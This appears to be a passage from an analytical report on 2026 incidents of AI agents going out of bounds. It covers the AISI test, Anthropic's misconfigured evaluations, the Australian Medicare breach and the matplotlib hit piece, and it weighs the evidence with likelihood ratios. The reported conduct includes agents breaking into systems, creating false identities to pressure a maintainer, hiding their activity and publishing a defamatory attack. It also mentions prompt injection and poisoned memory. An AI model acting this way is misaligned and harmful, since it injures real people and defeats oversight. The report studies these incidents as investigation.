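Later the same month, agents acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI gave agents a hacking challenge and found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

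In the most serious case, described in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

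The maintainer would have had good reason to suspect a human attacker. AISI could identify the agent because AISI was running it and had the logs. AISI called the case the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it had misread its situation. Its attempt to hide its activity doesn't settle the question, because an agent might do the same in what it believes is a simulation. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior".

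The 8% figure (10 of 122 runs) combines results from seven models, so it isn't the failure rate of any one of them. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 was responsible for the other nine runs. If each model had an equal share of the 122, Mythos 5 would have had about 17 runs and gone out of bounds in roughly half of them. The figures also don't apply to ordinary products, because AISI allowed internet access and switched off safety filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

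### Two briefer cases and what people contributed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that Anthropic's tests were accidentally connected to the internet, while AISI's were connected deliberately. If the agents thought the real systems were part of the test, the set-up may have caused that mistake.

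The Australian case began with a research task rather than a hacking test. According to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on healthcare on 18 June when it ran into blocks. It then broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics and gained access to three other government systems. The website holds aggregate figures, and a separate system holds individual claims. Australia's government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report the incident.

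The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". This suggests overreach, but there is much less evidence than in the Hugging Face case. An investigator would want the exact task, the text of the blocks and the transcript to see whether the agent understood that it had no permission to continue.

In all four cases, people had made the harmful action possible or more likely:

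| Incident | Assigned task | What people contributed | What nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | Exploit a specified flaw and retrieve a flag | Tasks that may have had no solution; safeguards off; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | An attack on another company |
| **AISI** | Solve a hacking challenge | Internet access; safety filters off; some misconfigured prompts; no live monitoring designed for the test | False identities and pressure on a real maintainer |
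| **Anthropic** | Complete hacking tests | An accidental internet connection | Breaches of three real organisations |
| **Medicare** | Research public healthcare spending | The research task and access to the web | Entry into government systems |

The unsolved tasks seem to have mattered a great deal in the incident at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

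People also missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. These missed chances matter when assigning responsibility, but they don't change the finding that no one requested the attack.

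### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that call such cases "control incidents". According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, a control incident is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, and that neither an operator nor an adversary directed.

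The espionage campaign GTG-1002 would fall outside this definition because people directed it. A threat that came from planted text would also fall outside it, because an adversary would have written the instruction. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but Hugging Face couldn't have known that on 16 July, when it still suspected an attacker.

The category covers only some unprompted actions. The furniture maker let its agent send email without approval. If nobody had limited what the agent could write, its threat might not count as a breach, even if no one had asked for it. The article's wording of the definition also leaves unclear how to classify an agent that follows another agent's orders, as many did in July.

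The guidance is mainly about training and testing advanced agents. According to Eurasia Review, the guidance recommends preserving evidence, notifying affected parties and checking containment before any activity resumes.

### Whose choice it was

People who agree on the facts of these incidents still disagree about how to describe them. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task, a tool or a password. He thinks much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in gaps that people left. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible.

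This side can cite the impossible tasks, the misconfigured prompts and the missing safeguards. Its best evidence may be a test that OpenAI ran after the incident. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it worked with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. OpenAI changed both together, though, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

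Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, told Scientific American that agents repeatedly took routes their operators hadn't authorised when those routes looked useful. Models from several developers have done this, and he argues that the companies still can't prevent it, despite enormous financial incentives to do so.

Several facts support him. In some of AISI's runs, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so an impossible task can't explain what they did. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. Others on the same message board refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The set-up evidently allowed different decisions, although sampling alone can also make the same model act differently from run to run.

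Degioanni's general claim is true, but it also applies to every agent that finishes its work without harming anyone, so it can't explain why agents went out of bounds in 10 of AISI's runs and not in the other 112. The specific errors in the set-up are more useful because investigators can correct them and measure what changes. Mitchell's argument fits the hacking tests well, but not the Medicare case, where the assigned task was research.

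Hobbhahn's comparison between developers also has a weakness, because most of these incidents happened in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Those similar conditions could explain some of the similarity between the models. The disagreement would narrow if researchers measured how often agents leave their assigned scope when the task is solvable, the limits are explicit and the normal safeguards are on. A rate near zero would favour Degioanni and Mitchell, while a high rate would make it much harder to blame the set-up.

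The furniture maker can't use either view to avoid responsibility. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that she doesn't think a company can escape responsibility by saying its AI acted on its own. If the investigator concludes that the agent made the threat unasked, the report should also say that the firm gave the agent access to the sales manager's old emails and let it send messages without approval.

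## The matplotlib case worked through

OpenAI and AISI ran the agents they investigated, so they had the logs. In the matplotlib case, outsiders have had to work from what the agent did in public and what its anonymous operator chose to disclose.

### The rejected code and the attack

Matplotlib is a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, wrote four posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In the first (Shambaugh, 2026), he explains that coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required that any new code involve a human who understood the changes.

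In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change through its GitHub account. Willison (2026) thought the submission was clearly AI-generated and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, which hinted at OpenClaw. In its post *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent claimed to have cut one operation's running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

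Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human beginners. In his second post, he says he had spent more time writing up the task than he would have needed to do it himself, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine to be worth including.

The agent looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The post accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom" and speculated about his personality, according to Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece*. The agent then linked to the post in the closed request. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent called this a "counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

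Shambaugh asked for help analysing the agent's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it from GitHub. In his third post, Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator didn't explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

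Shambaugh quotes much of the statement in his fourth post. The operator had installed OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, given the agent its own accounts, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work, and blog about it. The operator says they sent only short messages, and that when the agent mentioned a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

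The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But between these denials, the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out "not", since the sentence otherwise contradicts the rest of the statement. An investigator should still quote the sentence as written and ask the operator about it.

The operator also says their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent to act more professionally. In a GitHub comment, the agent described different guidance, to work out issues with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing". Both accounts put the guidance after the attack, which supports the operator's denial a little. But the agent's comment was already public when the operator wrote the statement, so the operator could have made the timing match. The comment is also confused, because the agent seems to say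 it deployed itself and gave itself the guidance.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh considers three explanations. These are his odds and his main evidence for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous:** the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | An existing blog and GitHub history; the 59-hour stretch; fast research and writing; AI-like style; the operator's denial; a persona file that fits the behaviour; the apology and the lack of further attacks |
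| **Directed:** the operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whom nobody can verify; a persona file that may be made up; the ability to message the agent throughout; possible motives such as attention or trolling; the six-day wait |
| **Human posing as an AI:** there was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a study that seemed to show many humans posing as bots on Moltbook |

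A cryptocurrency named after the agent also appeared one or two hours after the story began to spread on the forum Hacker News. Someone who profited from it would have had a motive to direct the attack, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent probably created it.

He presents the odds as his own judgment and doesn't calculate them. Likelihood ratios can help to check which pieces of evidence support them.

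### What 59 hours of activity can establish

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. To use it, an investigator first decides how likely each explanation seemed before that evidence, then multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts by assigning a 40% probability to an agent acting autonomously, 40% to an agent whose operator ordered the attack, and 20% to a human posing as an AI. Suppose an agent would have a 90% chance of producing an unbroken 59-hour record, whether or not its operator ordered the attack, and a human would have a 1% chance. These probabilities are invented.

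| Explanation | Before | Probability of the record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | 40% | 0.9 | 0.360 | about 50% |
| **Directed** | 40% | 0.9 | 0.360 | about 50% |
| **Human posing as an AI** | 20% | 0.01 | 0.002 | about 0.3% |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.722. The likelihood ratio is 90 for either kind of agent against a human, so the record nearly excludes a person who typed everything. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the starting odds. Someone who began at 80% for a human, with the rest split equally, would end at about 4%. If a person with a few scripts could produce such a record one time in ten, the original 20% for a human would fall to about 3%.

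The record is equally likely whether the agent acted autonomously or the operator directed the attack, because the operator could have typed an order in a few seconds at any point in the 59 hours. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record doesn't change the relative odds of the two explanations, although Shambaugh lists it as evidence for autonomous operation.

The record also doesn't rule out that a person wrote this one post while the agent did everything else. The operator evidently had access to the agent's blog, since they later uploaded a statement there. The speed of the attack is better evidence. Shambaugh thinks the research and two posts of about a thousand words came too quickly for manual work. But by the agent's account, about two hours passed between submitting the code and the public fight, which was perhaps enough time for a person using a chatbot. The exact time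 between the rejection and the post would be more informative, and GitHub's timestamps should help establish it.

Shambaugh's final odds are 15 to 1 for autonomous over human. To reach them with a likelihood ratio of 90, he would have had to start with odds of 6 to 1 in favour of a human. More likely, he would give the record a much lower ratio, or he counts possibilities that the record doesn't exclude. His odds of 75 to 20 for autonomous over directed can't come from the record, so they must come from other evidence or his prior beliefs.

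### Style, apology and silence

The agent's posts had lists, headings, bold text and other features common in AI writing. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and rambled more. A model would write posts like the agent's whether or not someone had told it to, so the style doesn't show whether the agent acted on its own. The style is strong evidence against a person having written the posts by hand, but much weaker evidence against a person having pasted them from a chatbot, which Shambaugh also counts as a human posing as an AI.

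The style and the 59-hour record are partly evidence of the same thing, that software was doing the work, so multiplying a large ratio for each would count some of this evidence twice. An investigator should ask how surprising the style would be if they already knew that software had run for 59 hours.

Shambaugh thinks the agent's apology doesn't fit a trolling motive, because a troll would probably have continued. Financial Express takes it as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent. Both could be right if the agent attacked Shambaugh unasked and apologised after the operator told it to act more professionally. But an operator who ordered the attack in anger might also have regretted it and wanted an apology once the criticism started. The apology is therefore evidence against a committed troll, but little evidence against such an operator.

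Shambaugh also thinks that the attack post staying online after the apology suggests no operator was present. But the operator says they were answering the agent's messages about the criticism, so they could have told it to take the post down. Either they didn't think of it or they didn't want to.

The six-day wait is similarly ambiguous. Shambaugh treats it as evidence that the attack wasn't an accident the operator regretted, but treats the operator coming forward at all as evidence against a directed attack. An operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to hide, but so would a careless one who saw thousands of angry comments. The wait may slightly favour a directed attack, because an innocent operator had more reason to stop the agent and explain, but the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

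The operator's denial is also weak evidence, because an operator would probably deny directing the attack whether or not they had done so. Shambaugh's view that the agent more likely acted autonomously than under direction therefore depends mainly on two points. An operator had little reason to expect a quarrel over a minor code change to go viral, which makes a plan to attract attention less likely. The published persona file, if genuine, also makes an unprompted attack more plausible.

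### The 54% figure

In support of his 5%, Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots, though he adds that the figure might include people who only prompted their agents. His description needs correcting because the figure corresponds to Li's timing test, which classed 54.8% of classifiable authors as human-influenced because they posted at irregular intervals.

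Li's figure counts authors rather than activity, and leaves out everyone who had posted too rarely to classify. Authors with irregular timing made up only about 10% of all authors in the data. Irregular timing also doesn't show that a person wrote anything. Without this study, the best argument for a human posing as an AI is that nobody had seen such an attack before, which isn't very persuasive because OpenClaw had been popular for only a few weeks.

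### The persona file

The published SOUL.md calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and not let humans or AI bully it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it tells the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and says everything else is fair game.

The file contains no conventional jailbreak. Shambaugh found no layers of role-play, injected code or strange strings of characters. The file doesn't mention maintainers, rejected code or retaliation, and its one rule arguably forbids the attack. If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for the attack, and it counts as unprompted action in this report's terms, with a note that the persona encouraged confrontation.

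The file's origin is uncertain, though. After the operator's disclosure, the agent's blog published a post that included a copy of SOUL.md, which matched the operator's version except that the last several lines were missing. The match is weak evidence that the file was in use on the day of the attack. The two copies cannot be treated as independent, because the operator controlled the agent, could post on its blog and had already shared the file.

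Shambaugh considers two versions of the explanation that the agent acted autonomously, which differ in who made its persona combative. Either the operator wrote the persona file that way and then didn't watch the agent closely enough, or the agent gradually made the file combative through its own edits. He doesn't give separate odds for the two versions and thinks the truth is probably in between, with the operator writing a few lines and the agent adding others later.

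| Clue | What it suggests | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelling "ammendment" | The operator wrote these lines | The agent could have copied them from a message |
| Several lines in typical AI style | The agent wrote them | OpenClaw's default file or a chatbot could have supplied them |
| An instruction to tell the user about any change to the file | The operator would have known about edits by the agent | The agent may not have obeyed, or the operator may have ignored the message |
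| The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file | The agent added or changed them | The operator benefits from this answer |

The apostrophes are another clue. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight ones. In his copy of SOUL.md, only the "Don't stand down" line has curly ones. Perhaps the operator pasted that line in from another program, although the agent could also have copied it from a web page. The copy in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) has straight apostrophes throughout, so an investigator would need the original file to find such clues.

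The two versions differ in who was responsible and what would prevent another attack. If the operator wrote the combative lines, they should have written a better file. If the agent added them, operators need to stop agents from editing their own standing instructions without approval.

Anyone can rerun the rejection with the published SOUL.md and with OpenClaw's default file. But they would have to guess which model to use, and without the agent's memory, a series of polite replies wouldn't rule out the published file as a cause.

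### The model and the text it had read

The operator switched among models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. As a result, no one has publicly established which model was behind the attack. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes that OpenClaw works with any language model, which would include one that somebody had altered to remove its refusals.

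Shambaugh's list doesn't cover an altered model. If one wrote the attack without being told to, the case would fit his autonomous explanation but would be little evidence of how ordinary models behave. He argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked through their websites. Such refusals would be weak evidence that the agent's model was altered, because the agent had a different system prompt and a long history of earlier work. Ordinary models might also accept a request for a blog post about discrimination against AI contributors.

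Prompt injection is also possible. The agent read GitHub comments and other people's code, and any of it could have contained planted instructions. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) cites experiments in which injected content and poisoned memory changed the behaviour of OpenClaw agents. There is no public sign that anyone did this to MJ Rathbun before the attack, but that is weak evidence against it because the public can't see everything the agent read.

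Later events show how easily such text can mislead people. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the case, their safety filters often ended the conversation, and he thought this was because the subject was too sensitive. Two readers suggested instead that the chatbots had stopped because people had posted a string that makes Claude refuse to answer across the agent's GitHub pages, which the chatbots would have read. One of the readers also reported many attempts at prompt injection there. An investigator who reads those pages today has to separate what was there before the attack from what people added afterwards.

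Moltbook could have influenced the agent without anyone intending it or mentioning Shambaugh. The operator says the agent spent time on the site early on. It might have read posts about humans mistreating AI and saved some of that attitude in its memory or SOUL.md. To check this, an investigator would need the agent's Moltbook sessions and every version of the two files.

Shambaugh's 75% is thus an upper limit on the probability that an unmodified model acted unprompted. If an altered model or planted text accounted for a fifth of that 75%, the probability would be 60%.

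### The sceptics and Shambaugh's reply

Sceptics such as Daniel Feenberg, in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), argue that nobody should call the attack autonomous without seeing what the operator told the agent. The AI Incident Database is similarly cautious in its title for the case, which describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the post. The sceptics are right about the evidence, and the question should stay open, but their objection doesn't show that the operator ordered the attack.

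Some of Shambaugh's readers suspect that the operator was deliberately behind the attack. A reader who signs as "ag" thinks the operator very probably wanted to punish Shambaugh for rejecting the program, and that AI enthusiasts like to present deliberate behaviour as an innocent error. Évelyne finds the attack so different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog that she suspects the operator was role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally.

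However, the agent had just been rejected for being an AI, which is unusual and could also have changed its tone. Comparing its replies to other rejections would help. If it had answered twenty similar ones politely, the attack would suggest a special cause, such as an order from a person, but the model might also respond this way about once in twenty times.

Shambaugh replies that the harm is serious whichever explanation is true. If the operator ordered the attack, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people and be almost impossible to trace. If the agent acted without being told to, then software can attack someone who gets in its way.

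Shambaugh suffered the same attack in either case, and about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Platforms also have the same reason to make operators traceable, and people in his position need the same help.

It doesn't hold for questions about models or about the operator's guilt. A directed attack would show what a model will write on request, while an unprompted one would be evidence of what models do by themselves. The cause also matters for predicting how often attacks will happen. If agents attack only when told to, the number of attacks depends on how many people want to harass someone. But if each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking somebody unprompted in a given month, there will be about ten attacks a month without any operator wanting one.

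### Records that would settle it

Press reports can't fill the gaps. Ars Technica withdrew its article on the case because it contained AI-generated quotes that Shambaugh had never said. These records would be much better:

| Record | Who may have it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the call that produced the attack | One of the model providers, unless the operator ran the model locally | Which model wrote the post, and whether its input contained an order or planted text |
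| Session transcript and the operator's messages | The operator; the messaging service | Whether the operator ordered or approved the attack, or had just told the agent to respond as it liked |
| All versions of SOUL.md, with the agent's edits | The operator | Who wrote the combative lines, and which version was in force that day |
| Memory files and Moltbook sessions | The operator; partly Moltbook | Whether the agent had absorbed or been fed hostile text |
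| Logins and access keys | GitHub | Whether a person was using the account when the post appeared |

The second row covers a case between an autonomous attack and a directed one. If the operator answered the news of the rejection with "respond how you want", the attack followed from an ambiguous instruction. The operator would have truthfully denied ordering it, but the agent would have had permission to reply as it chose.

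Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controlled the account, but not that their story was true. OpenClaw stores its data on the operator's machine, so the operator could edit most of its records before sharing them. The model provider's logs are harder to fake. The attack is a distinctive text of about 1,100 words, so any provider that still has its logs could search them for it without knowing who the operator is.
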